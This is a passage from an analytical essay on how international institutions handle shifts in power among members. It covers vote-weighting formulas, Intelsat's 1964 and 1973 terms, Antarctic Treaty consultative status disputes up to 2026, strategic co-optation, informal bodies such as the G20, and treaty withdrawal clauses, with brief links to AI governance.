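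Strong states may also choose to take fewer votes than their economies would justify. Kaya cites Stone's argument that they give weak states a disproportionate share so that weak states will agree to rules the strong would otherwise dominate. A gap between votes and economic power therefore does not always mean that an organization has failed to keep up. A gap that grows because incumbents can block change is more worrying.

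### Gaming, floors for founders and rewards for building up

Tying votes to an indicator gives members a reason to inflate it. IMF members have some reason not to, because a larger quota also means a larger payment. A seat reserved for the most advanced nuclear states brings no such added payment. A security agreement could use one declared measure of capability to set a member's votes, its dues and the number of inspections it must accept. A state that exaggerated its capability would then pay more and face more inspections, while hiding capability would lose it votes.

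Members can also manipulate the choice of indicator, which may be harder to prevent. Each government can calculate its share under any proposed formula before it takes a position. Governments would probably agree more easily before they know who will gain, which is another reason to write the formula at the beginning.

Founders often write rules that protect their own share of power. The veto in the Security Council, the ILO's rule on ratification and the IMF's 85 percent threshold all let states that benefit from the existing distribution block a new one. Updating the voting weights every year does little to shift power if the founder can still veto every important decision. But a founder may refuse to join without some protection. One compromise is to guarantee the founder a minimum share of the votes that falls on a schedule, starting at, say, 40 percent and dropping two percentage points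 each year. The founder would have time to adjust, and its partners would know when its veto would end.

A more serious objection is that in security agreements, if votes follow military or technological capability, members gain influence by building what the agreement is supposed to limit. Voting thresholds can make this worse. In the three-member example, a founder with 49 percent of the votes has a third of the power, and one with 51 percent has all of it. A founder near the threshold would therefore gain a lot from a small build-up, and the other members would have just as much reason to build up to prevent it. Votes that followed computing power could have this effect in an agreement that limits AI development.

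Nuclear history gives only weak evidence that acquiring nuclear weapons gains a state formal votes. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT, but the Charter named them in June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test. The government in Beijing tested a weapon in 1964 and took China's seat seven years later, after a long dispute over which government represented the country. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and still has no permanent seat. A formula that openly converted capability into votes would give states a much clearer incentive to build up that capability than these cases do.

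The usual alternative to basing votes on capability is to base them on contribution. A state could earn votes by paying for inspections, or by supplying inspectors and detection equipment, without adding to its own arsenal. Compliance could also count, though it works better as a condition for voting than as a way to rank members. Under the UN Charter, for example, a state that falls two years behind on its dues normally loses its vote in the General Assembly. A breach of an arms limit is harder to establish than unpaid dues, and a majority might use a false accusation to silence a rival, so an independent inspectorate would have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

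Votes based on contributions also adjust only if rising states are allowed to contribute more. In the IMF's fifteenth review, the United States opposed new voting shares but proposed extending an arrangement for members to lend the organization money, which earns them no votes. At the IAEA, members eliminated the seats for contributors when they rewrote the Board's rules in the early 1970s.

Even when contribution is measured fairly, basing votes on it may give too little weight to the state whose support matters most. A rising power that pays little into the agreement would have few votes, although it might have the best alternative to membership and do the most damage by leaving. The other members would then need another way to keep it from leaving, such as giving it a larger share of the gains.

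## Intelsat as a case of votes that fell with the founder's share of use

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States founded it with its allies in 1964. At the time, the United States had a clear lead in the technology and 61 percent of the votes. By 1996 the US share of the votes had fallen to 19 percent, still the largest of any member.

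### Why the United States shared its lead

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Hadshar and MacAskill explain why the United States did not build a satellite system alone, although it could have. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to reach developing countries before Soviet influence did. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system for rich countries only. A system imposed by the United States would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and either build ground stations or let Americans build them.

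In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system with other countries. The US government then negotiated with a small group of allies. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, partly because developing countries would have wanted one vote per state, and it insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology.

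Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a promise of new terms later, and the United States wanted the first terms to last as long as possible. According to Forethought, the United States was willing to give up later influence because it cared most about the early decisions, above all the type of satellite. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. The US government preferred satellites that stay above the same part of the Earth, because poor countries could use them with simpler equipment. COMSAT ordered the first of these in April 1964, four months before the agreement opened for signature, according to the company's own history (COMSAT 1978).

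### A majority with limits

Under the interim treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member had a quota that determined its share of costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American quota because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico were included.

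Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex lists it as 61.0, and the 19 quotas there add up to 100 only with the higher figure. New members reduced all existing quotas in proportion, but their combined original quotas could not exceed 17 percent, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6 percent. If it had started at 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9, and the United States would have lost its majority.

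Most decisions needed a simple majority, which the United States had by itself. But 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, major contracts and launches, needed the American vote plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so at first the United States also needed some European support. The European members had 30.5 points, and it took more than 26.5 to block one of these decisions, so nearly all of them had to vote together to block it.

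If a decision about the first satellites was still blocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, and the United States could then proceed with its three non-European allies. This gave it the most control over the decisions it cared about most, which the Europeans could delay but not stop.

The 12.5-point rule would have protected the Europeans less as membership grew. If newcomers had used their full allowance, the United States could have met the requirement with the newcomers' votes alone. But the governing committee rarely had to rely on these rules because it made most decisions unanimously.

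### The promised renegotiation

The interim treaty required the committee to recommend permanent terms by January 1, 1969, and required the United States to call a conference within three months of receiving them. Members were to aim for new terms by the start of 1970. The new terms had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to help set general policy. But the interim treaty would stay in force until new terms replaced it, so it worked like a review clause rather than an expiry date, and a failure to agree would have favored the United States.

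The first conference met in February 1969 and set up a committee to narrow the proposals. A second conference met a year later. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, which a working group spent most of 1970 turning into a draft. The final conference approved the text in May 1971. These talks took 27 months, compared with about six for the main talks in 1964. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms that will last, but negotiators also had many more countries to satisfy.

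The new treaty took effect on February 12, 1973, three years late. It first needed approval by two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so the treaty could not have taken effect without its approval. The table compares the interim terms with those of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971).

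| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites, updated every year |
| American votes | 61 percent at first, with a floor of 50.6 | The American share of use, up to 40 percent |
| Important decisions | The American vote plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some decisions after 60 days | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three |
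| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT for up to six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The United States could have kept the interim terms by refusing to sign, so it is not obvious why it accepted these changes. In the two-state example, a founder at a review gives up only what it must to keep its partner from leaving. Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, but in 1971 the Europeans still had no alternative to it. Their first communications satellite, the French-German Symphonie, went up in 1974 on an American rocket, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

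The Europeans may have gained some bargaining power from what they were expected to build. But the United States probably also had less reason to resist, because it already had the type of satellite it wanted and the system had achieved global coverage in 1969. Forcing its allies to stay on the old terms would have damaged the reputation for cooperation that it had founded Intelsat to gain. The promise of 1964 made refusal more embarrassing, though it could not have compelled the United States to agree.

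### How votes followed use after 1973

Every March 1, Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share from what that member owed for using the satellites over the previous six months. A member that owed 10 percent of the charges normally had to own 10 percent of Intelsat and provide 10 percent of its new capital. Every member had a share of at least 0.05 percent.

*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives a financial reason for these updates, which later reduced American control. If shares stayed fixed while use changed, some members would own much more of the system than they used, and others much less, so they would have to transfer more and more money to one another.

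Votes on the board of governors came from the part of a member's share that reflected international traffic and a few similar services. If a member's share would have given it more than 40 percent of the votes, the board divided the excess equally among the other governors. Even with 40 percent, the United States needed at least three other governors to join it in blocking a decision, because all the governors except three could approve one whatever their voting weight. It could not veto amendments either, because approval by 85 percent of the member states was enough.

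At each update, members with rising shares paid those with falling shares, based on the value of Intelsat's assets. If the assets were worth $400 million after depreciation and debts, a member that lost two percentage points would receive $8 million and owe less toward future satellites. A founder that gave up votes therefore got back part of its investment, which it would not have done if members had only reassigned the votes.

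The American share had fallen to 19 percent by 1996, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office. At one annual update, though, the share rose by about two points to 20 percent, based on usage and investment, according to Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%*.

This decline was not a direct measure of lost American power. A country's share of use falls when other countries' traffic grows faster than its own, or when its callers switch to cables. In the second case, the country loses votes because its alternatives have improved, which also makes it easier for the country to leave. A formula based on use can therefore give a member less say just when the others most need to persuade it to stay.

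### How competition ended the organization

For its first two decades Intelsat had little competition. The Soviet Union founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. By 1977 Intelsat had more than 100 members, and COMSAT reported at the start of 1978 that about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications went by satellite. A call from New York to London had cost $12 before the first satellite and by then cost $5 or less.

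Members began to build their own systems, first for domestic use in the 1970s and then for whole regions in the 1980s. The treaty required them to consult Intelsat first, to avoid technical interference and, for international systems, significant economic harm. But Intelsat could only make recommendations, so European countries could build a regional system, Eutelsat, without leaving Intelsat. This flexibility probably helped keep them as members, but it also made them less dependent on Intelsat.

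In 1984 the United States authorized private companies to compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fiber-optic cable followed in 1988, and cables took over much of the telephone traffic on the routes they served. A RAND study found that annual growth in Intelsat's full-time voice and data circuits dropped from about 25 percent in 1980 to 7 percent later in the decade. Intelsat turned to other services, such as broadcast video, but faced competition there too. Wear (1995), Intelsat's general counsel, acknowledged in *INTELSAT* that the industry no longer needed government patronage.

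Competition also divided the members. Intelsat had to charge the same rates everywhere, so when it cut prices to compete in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. Forethought argues that rich countries lost interest in supporting the system, and that the end of the Cold War removed much of America's motive for doing so. GAO found that developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat, because they doubted that private companies would serve them. Some other members thought Intelsat made decisions too slowly for a fast-changing market.

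In 2001 the members privatized Intelsat. *Communication Breakdown*, an article on the privatization, points to the spread of private satellites and undersea cables as a reason. Once members could buy similar services elsewhere, they gained less from owning a system together, whatever their share of the votes. As with the coffee agreements, better terms could not have made up for that loss. The United States also did not need a majority in Intelsat to encourage Intelsat's competitors, because it controlled access to the US market.

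### Which rules and circumstances mattered

Intelsat operated for 28 years under the permanent terms, and its founder stayed throughout. The annual formula probably helped, because it let votes change without another negotiation, whereas IMF members have to agree on each redistribution. Intelsat could also calculate use from its own bills, which left members little to dispute. A member that wanted more votes had to buy more of the service and contribute more capital, both of which helped the organization.

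The interim stage probably mattered too. The Europeans might have refused a permanent American majority, and the United States might have refused a cap of 40 percent while its lead was greatest. Temporary terms let both sides begin without settling how votes would be divided permanently. But Intelsat usually decided by consensus even in the 1990s, so the voting rules may have mattered less than they appear to.

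Several circumstances also made it easier for the United States to give up votes. It had political as well as financial reasons to want allies and developing countries to take part. The market was growing quickly, so the US share of use could fall while its own use increased. The United States also kept influence through COMSAT, which managed the system until 1979, and through its rockets, which other Western countries depended on until the same year. In 1965 the US government had prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, though it later relaxed this policy.

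Members also had little opportunity to cheat. Each could see whether its calls went through, and Intelsat could suspend a member that did not pay its share of the investment. The treaty did not cover satellites used only for national security, so the United States could lose votes in Intelsat without losing control of its military communications. Hadshar and MacAskill, who propose Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, acknowledge that military uses would be much more important in such a project.

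## Membership rules for joining, taking part and leaving

Intelsat's formula changed how much say each member had, whereas membership rules determine whether a state belongs, whether every member takes part in decisions, and how a member may leave. A power shift can strain an agreement because the rising state is outside it, is a member without a say, or because a founder no longer wants to stay.

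### Who may join

Some agreements are open to any state that accepts the obligations. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, is open to every member of the UN. In a club like the G7, the existing members choose whom to invite. Other organizations set conditions that applicants must meet first. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* recounts that in the mid-2000s the European Union told countries that wanted to join to leave their investment treaties with the United States. The EU later asked them only to remove the provisions that conflicted with EU law, and they did.

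A rising state can plan to join an agreement if the entry conditions are published, but not if it has to wait for an invitation. A founder may prefer invitations because they let it keep out a rival that would meet published conditions. Koremenos and colleagues conjectured that strict entry rules help against cheating and broad ones help with disputes over shares, so a founder worried about both has to compromise.

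### Entry standards as a signal

Members often cannot tell whether an applicant means to cooperate. Entry standards can help if they are harder for an unreliable state to meet than for a reliable one. For example, a government that depends on its generals gives up much more by promising to put its army under civilian control than a government that already plans to do so.

Suppose membership is worth 30 to any applicant. The table shows who applies under standards of different strictness.

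| Standards | Cost to a reliable state | Cost to an unreliable state | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 20 | Both |
| Strict | 10 | 40 | Only the reliable state |
| Very strict | 35 | 140 | Neither |

Entry standards help members tell reliable states from unreliable ones only if membership is worth the effort of meeting them for a reliable state but not for an unreliable one. A shift in power can change this. A reliable state that grows strong enough to do nearly as well alone may no longer find membership worth that effort, so strict standards may keep out the state whose membership the others need most. If membership instead becomes valuable enough that unreliable states also meet the standards, members can no longer use them to tell the two apart.

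Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applied this reasoning to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had all belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The study belongs to the rational design project and takes up its conjecture that members restrict entry more when they are unsure of one another's aims (M2). Before they could join, the three candidates had to meet standards such as democratic government and civilian control of the armed forces. These requirements built trust between the candidates and the alliance, but enlargement weakened trust between NATO and Russia, which stayed outside.

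When an alliance expands, an outsider has to judge whether its aims are peaceful. Suppose the outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the alliance is peaceful, and that a peaceful alliance would expand 50 percent of the time and a hostile one 90 percent. After seeing the alliance expand, the outsider should lower its estimate to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.18), or about 69 percent. If it cooperates only when at least 75 percent sure, it will now stop, even if the alliance is peaceful. Entry standards assure existing members that new ones are reliable, but they don't help here because they give the outsider no evidence about the alliance's plans.

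NATO enlargement may not have been the main reason that relations with Russia soured. Russian leaders seem to have cared more about their loss of status than about a military threat, and unilateral Western air strikes may have angered them more than NATO's new borders did. But being left out also lowers a country's status, so a founder that admits its friends first still risks souring relations with the countries it excludes. The founder could reassure them by accepting something that a hostile alliance would refuse, such as inspections of its own forces.

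### Earning a say in Antarctica

An agreement can also admit a state without giving it a say in decisions. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. It now has 58 members, but only 29 of them, the "consultative parties", make decisions, and because they decide by consensus, any one of them can block a proposal (Ferrada, 2026, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*).

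The Antarctic Treaty gives its twelve founders a permanent say. According to the treaty text in the National Science Foundation's *The Antarctic Treaty*, a state that joined later is entitled to take part only "during such time as" it shows its interest by doing substantial research in Antarctica, such as by setting up a research station or sending an expedition. On paper, then, only later members could lose their say by stopping research.

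The higher tier, the consultative parties, also has a security privilege. Only they may appoint inspectors, and every member's stations must be open to inspection at any time. In January 2026 the United States inspected sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026).

The Antarctic Treaty lowers the stakes of admitting new states to decision-making. Several founders claimed parts of Antarctica. The treaty neither cancels these claims nor requires anyone to recognize them, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. A rising state that builds a dozen stations therefore gains a say in the rules but no territory. The claimants would probably have been more reluctant to admit new states if each could also have demanded land.

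The higher tier grew for several decades, starting with Poland in 1977. By July 2008, when the National Science Foundation last updated its page, 16 newcomers had reached it, including Brazil, China, India and South Korea. *Antarctic Treaty*, published by the Antarctic tour operators' association (IAATO), still lists all 16 and adds only the Czech Republic. The treaty, which twelve states wrote during the Cold War, thus gave several rising powers the same veto as its founders without an amendment.

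### How the higher tier closed

To become a consultative party to the Antarctic Treaty, a state must pass a research test and, since 1998, must also have accepted the treaty's Environmental Protocol. Acceptance of the Protocol is easy to check. The existing consultative parties must all agree that the applicant has passed the research test, which makes the test less technical than it could have been. Ferrada describes this last step as political.

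Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Ukraine, a consultative party, opposed Belarus's application after Russia invaded Ukraine with Belarusian support. Ukraine's national Antarctic center, NASC, said it had blocked the application for this reason and noted that Belarus has only a seasonal station. Russia and China questioned whether Canada does enough research. Canada had wide support, but it has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national program, so the objection had some basis in the research test.

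In May 2026 the consultative parties met in Hiroshima and again considered applications from Belarus and Canada, along with one from Türkiye, but could not agree on any of the three. A procedural problem delayed a request from Colombia until the next meeting, which South Korea will host in May 2027. Türkiye seemed to come close to approval in private negotiations, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*. The Odessa Journal reported that India argued for promoting all the applicants or none. Japan, the host, had asked governments to judge each case separately, but Ferrada finds that opposition to one applicant made opposition to another more likely.

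It is legally disputed whether the members of the Antarctic Treaty may refuse consultative status to a state that meets the research test. Shibata (2024) argues that they may not, because meeting the test gives a state a legal right to the status and nothing else counts. When Poland applied in 1977, Britain wanted the members to "admit" it, while the United States said they should only acknowledge that it had qualified. The American view prevailed, but the members still had to make the acknowledgment together. The treaty's wording supports Shibata, since it says that a state doing the research "shall be entitled" to take part. But an applicant has no practical way to enforce this right against a member that refuses to acknowledge that it meets the test.

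Every promotion also adds a veto. If each consultative party had an independent 2 percent chance of objecting to an applicant, the applicant would have a 78 percent chance of approval by the original twelve parties, but only a 56 percent chance with 29. Real objections come in blocs, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. They suggest that a tier with a consensus rule tends to become harder to join as it grows, even if nobody raises the standard for admission.

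A founder could keep such a tier open by letting someone else apply the entry test, as the International Labour Organization partly does with its impartial committee. In Antarctica, a scientific panel could assess an applicant's research, and the members could reject its finding only by a large majority. A member at war with an applicant's ally would then need to persuade other members to block the applicant. But a state might be less willing to join a treaty that could force it to accept such an applicant.

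### What changed in Antarctica after thirty years

Since the treaty's first thirty years ended in June 1991, any consultative party has been able to call a conference of all members to review it. A majority of the states at that conference can approve an amendment if that majority includes most of the consultative parties.

But the amendment still takes effect only after every consultative party has ratified it, so a majority can propose a change but any one of these parties can block it. If the amendment has not taken effect within two years, any member may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The treaty contains no other right to withdraw, so a frustrated rising state needs a conference, a majority for its proposal and about four years before it can lawfully leave.

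This combination is unusual and in some ways clever. A state cannot leave whenever it likes, and a government that blocks a widely supported change knows that others may leave in response. The pressure on a founder depends on which states would leave. If a state with many stations left, it would do serious damage and would no longer be bound by the ban on new territorial claims.

Members without consultative status have much less protection. Once all the consultative parties have ratified an amendment, every other member has two years to accept it or it counts as having withdrawn from the treaty.

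Consensus has made the ordinary rules slow to change as well. In Hiroshima an overwhelming majority of members supported making the emperor penguin a specially protected species, because it is losing the sea ice it depends on. Without consensus, they had to settle for more monitoring and for using existing measures. So the Antarctic Treaty has been better at bringing rising states into its decisions than at letting them change anything afterwards.

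### Trading privileges for support

A founder may also bargain directly with a rising state over that state's place in an institution. In *Trading privileges for support*, Kruck and Zangl call this strategic co-optation. The established powers give the rising state a privilege, such as a seat or a special status, in return for its support of the institution. Kruck and Zangl distinguish co-optation from the accommodation of new powers described by realist theories and the integration described by liberal ones.

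A founder and a rising state can trade a seat for support when each values what it gets more than what it gives. Suppose the rising state values a seat at 8, and the founder values the influence it would lose by granting one at 5. Suppose also that the founder values the rising state's support at 10, and the rising state values what it would give up by providing that support at 6. The founder then gains 5 from the exchange and the rising state gains 2. If the rising state could do more by opposing the institution, it would ask for more than a seat.

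In 2008 India, which had built nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted international inspections in return for de facto recognition as a nuclear power. The treaty's text did not change, and inspectors gained access they would not otherwise have had. But the nonproliferation regime gained India's support partly by weakening its own main rule, because other governments could conclude that a state that builds nuclear weapons will be forgiven if it waits long enough.

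A privilege is also usually harder to take back than support. Once a rising state has a permanent seat, it can stop helping and keep the seat. A founder that foresees this may refuse to offer one. Under the Antarctic rule, newcomers keep their say only while they keep doing research. A founder could similarly offer a seat for a fixed term and renew it as long as the new member pays its share or accepts inspections. The rising state would want some assurance that the founder won't invent reasons not to renew.

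*Cooptation in great power rivalries* argues that rivals often use such trades to build order within their own blocs and across them. Co-optation is therefore relevant to hostile states as well as friendly ones, though promises between hostile states will be harder to believe.

A state that founds an institution may later regret admitting others. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) describes a sequence in which the leading state creates an exclusive institution to keep control, then lets in the excluded states after they contest it. The leading state loses control as the membership grows, and eventually turns away from the institution to new, more exclusive ones. The paper traces this sequence in the United States' turn against the WTO.

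The argument implies that when an agreement admits a rising state and gives it what it wants, that state has less reason to break away, but the founder may have more. The founder won't necessarily break away, though. The United States stayed in Intelsat as its share of the votes fell, and on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when members added seats for new nuclear states. In both cases it kept something it valued, and the rules did little to restrict its own policies. WTO rulings, by contrast, went against American tariffs that had strong support at home.

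### Informal bodies

States can also avoid the question of formal privileges by meeting in an informal intergovernmental organization, which holds regular meetings of high-level officials but has no treaty or permanent staff. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) argues that such bodies are useful during a power shift because governments can change who attends and what they discuss without amending a treaty. Members do not have to agree on which states will be strongest in twenty years or whether the shift will last.

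Vabulas and Snidal expect a rough sequence. Established powers first use informal bodies to coordinate among themselves, as they did in the G7. The G7 began in 1973 as a meeting of finance ministers from France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Japan, Italy and Canada had joined by 1976. Rising powers then form their own groups to press for change. Brazil, Russia, India and China first met as the BRICS in 2006, and South Africa joined after 2010. They demanded more votes at the IMF and World Bank and set up the New Development Bank as an alternative. Finally, both sides meet in a common body, such as the G20.

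The G20 shows how quickly a rising power can gain a place in an international forum. The G8 created it in 1999 for finance ministers and central bankers, and its members produce about 85 percent of the world's output. During the 2008 financial crisis, governments turned it into a summit of national leaders because Western countries could no longer manage such a crisis alone. China gained a regular place among the leading economies within weeks, and in return it took on more responsibility for managing the world economy. A comparable change in IMF votes would have required years of negotiation and the consent of the US Congress.

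Informal bodies can drop members easily too. Russia joined the G7 in 1997, which made it the G8, and the other members expelled Russia in 2014 after it invaded Crimea. Removing a state from a formal organization is much harder.

Vabulas and Snidal's data, which they call suggestive, fit this account loosely. Of the informal bodies in their dataset, 68 percent date from after 1990, when China's rapid growth began. Among the later bodies that they connect with the power shift, 35 percent include the United States but not China, 29 percent include China but not the United States, and 35 percent include both. Bodies with both countries became more common after 2008. But this classification is based only on whether each country is a member, and states create informal bodies for many other reasons, such as speed and secrecy.

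Informal bodies are more flexible, but they bind their members less. A government that breaks a G20 promise has violated no treaty, and a body without staff cannot run inspections or hold equipment. The G20 also leaves out about 90 percent of the world's states. An informal group could help great powers agree on new terms for a security treaty, or keep them talking after one expires, but it could not replace the inspectorate. It may also weaken the formal organization. The BRICS meetings gave rising powers a place to develop their own alternatives, and states with better alternatives ask more of the formal organization.

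### Withdrawal as insurance

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy, because a government can commit to more if it knows it can leave should the agreement turn out badly.

Suppose a government can choose between a modest agreement and an ambitious one, each lasting ten years. The modest one is worth 8 a year for certain, or 80 in total. The ambitious one has a 70 percent chance of a gain of 20 a year and a 30 percent chance of a loss of 30 a year. Without a right to leave, it is worth 140 − 90 = 50 on average, so the government chooses the modest one. Now suppose the government can leave, and finds out by the end of the first year which outcome it faces.

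| Notice required | Years of losses if things go badly | Average value of the ambitious agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 122 |
| 3 years | 4 | 104 |
| 5 years | 6 | 86 |
| 6 years | 7 | 77 |
| No right to leave | 10 | 50 |

The government will choose the ambitious agreement if the notice period is five years or less. But if its partner must first build something that becomes worthwhile only after three years of cooperation, the partner will want at least three years' notice. A notice period of three to five years satisfies both.

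Helfer stresses that leaving an agreement can be too easy or too hard. If it is too easy, states will leave whenever the rules are inconvenient, and the others will invest less in an agreement they don't expect to last. If it is too hard, some states won't join, and those that do may break the rules when complying becomes too burdensome.

The most common notice periods for withdrawal are six months and a year. Koremenos and Nau, whose work Helfer reviews, studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60 percent had a withdrawal clause. Human rights treaties nearly always have one, while more than half of the security agreements do not. Most of the sampled treaties have only two parties, so the figures may understate how common these clauses are in larger agreements.

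Some treaties also make a state wait several years after joining before it can give notice. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods where members are tempted to cheat, and longer waiting periods where a government's promises about the future are hard to believe. Both findings fit the idea that negotiators choose these terms for a purpose. The variety is considerable:

| Agreement | When a member may leave | What happens next |
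|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | At any time | The member is out after three months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | From the end of 1936, with two years' notice | The treaty ends for everyone |
| Antarctic Treaty | After an approved amendment has failed to take effect for two years | The member is out two years later |
| Many two-country investment treaties | As the treaty provides | Existing investments stay protected for another 10 to 20 years |
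| Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war | At any time | A state already at war stays bound until the conflict is over |

The protection of existing investments is worth copying where members have built something they cannot easily move. A security agreement could similarly continue inspections for some years after a state leaves. The other members would then be able to see if the state was building weapons, although inspections would not prevent it from doing so.

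Most withdrawal clauses don't require a departing state to give reasons, and the usual notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms-control treaties are the main exception. They often require a state to explain why it is leaving, but the state itself generally decides whether its reason is good enough. The requirement can still be useful, because a government that has to name a threat publicly gives the other members a chance to respond, or to offer something that removes the threat, before the notice period ends.

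After a power shift, a notice period for withdrawal gives members a deadline for renegotiation. In the two-state example, the partner gets 30 a year under the treaty and could get 35 alone. If it must give two years' notice, it loses 10 in total by waiting, which hardly weakens its threat to leave, and the founder has two years to make a better offer. With three months' notice, the founder may not have enough time. A very long notice period would let the founder keep collecting its old share, so the founder would have less reason to renegotiate quickly.

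### Withdrawal as a threat

A state can also use its right to leave as leverage for better terms while it is still strong. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and stopped funding them. Both organizations came under pressure to change, and the United States later rejoined. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies had left and rejoined both organizations, as well as the World Health Organization.

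The most effective example in Helfer's account is the creation of the WTO. The old GATT had special provisions for developing countries. As the Uruguay Round ended, the United States and the European Communities left the old agreement and joined the new one, which states had to accept as a whole. Developing countries could no longer keep the old terms with their largest customers, so they had to accept obligations that favored the rich countries or lose treaty access to those countries' markets.

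The two-state example shows why this worked. At first the founder gets 70 from the treaty and could get 55 alone, so its threat to end all cooperation is not credible. But it could offer to replace the treaty with one that gives it 80 and its partner 20. Once the founder leaves the old treaty, the partner must choose between 20 under the new one and 15 alone, so it will take the 20. A withdrawal clause meant to protect weaker members can therefore help the strongest one. The partner could guard against this with a rule barring members from joining a competing agreement for some years after they leave, though a strong founder might refuse to sign that.

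### How often states leave

Withdrawal is a regular part of treaty practice, though many lawyers used to treat it as rare and shocking. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They came from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, or 3.5 percent, so a treaty that lost any members lost about eight on average.

These numbers include withdrawals that do not show a regime failing because power has shifted among its members. States that agree on a new treaty may have to leave the one it replaces, so their withdrawal is not necessarily a loss of cooperation. They often leave in groups, which helps to explain why the withdrawals are so concentrated. Other states leave to protest particular rulings. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries left human rights agreements after international bodies interpreted them in a way that effectively abolished the death penalty.

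The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests that states leave more because of a gap between their real power and their formal rights than because of the withdrawal clause itself. Declining Western founders lose votes, find it harder to assemble majorities and lose their close ties to an organization's staff. The article suggests that special privileges or vetoes could help keep the most important states in. However, a rising state wants the opposite, and the arrangement would work only if that state accepted it.

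### When the founder leaves

The United States has left or stopped supporting many of the organizations it helped to found. During President Trump's first term, it withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, the nuclear deal with Iran and UNESCO, among others. The memorandum of January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies.

*Bound to Retreat* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Schütte, 2025) argues roughly that the United States is giving up on multilateral institutions it helped found but can no longer control. It traces the retreat to China's rise, this loss of control and growing doubts among Americans, and dates its beginning to the end of the Cold War. If the paper is right, a change of president won't reverse the retreat for long.

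Over the longer record, decline seems to be only part of the explanation. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* collects cases in which the United States ended its support for an international institution. These cases are more common than people often assume and are not confined to periods of relative decline or to presidents who prefer to act alone. The US withdrawals from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO were attempts to change organizations in which the United States was still the strongest member. A founder may therefore leave because it is losing power or because it is strong enough not to need the other members.

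A two-member agreement ends when the founder leaves. A larger one can continue if the remaining members' combined benefit still exceeds the cost. Suppose a founder and four partners fund an inspectorate that costs 60 a year. The founder pays 24 and each partner pays 9. The inspectorate is worth 14 to each partner, so each gains 5. If the founder leaves, inspectors can no longer visit its sites, and the inspectorate is worth only 12 to each partner. The total of 48 is less than the cost of 60, so the partners will close it. If they can run a smaller one for 40, it will survive, because each partner will pay 10 and gain 2.

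When the founder of an agreement leaves, each remaining partner would like the others to pay. Someone has to propose a smaller budget and persuade the rest, a job the founder used to do. In the book *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild argues that an institution is more likely to last if other members are willing and able to lead it. They need money or other hard resources, and enough standing for the rest to follow them. In *Multilateralism without the United States*, Louis (2025) interviews Heinkelmann-Wild about whether the European Union could take on this role.

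Members can prepare for the founder's departure. They could agree in writing how the remaining states will divide its dues and votes, require it to keep paying during the notice period, and train inspectors from several countries. If the founder supplies all the detection equipment, the organization should own some of it. These precautions also weaken the founder's threat to leave, so it may resist them while it is strong.

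None of this helps much if the founder is the main state the agreement is meant to restrain. A fund can replace a lost contributor, but an arms limit loses much of its purpose when it no longer covers the state with the most weapons. The remaining members may then leave too, since they would be limiting their own weapons while the most dangerous state was not.

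## Evidence on whether flexible institutions outlast power shifts

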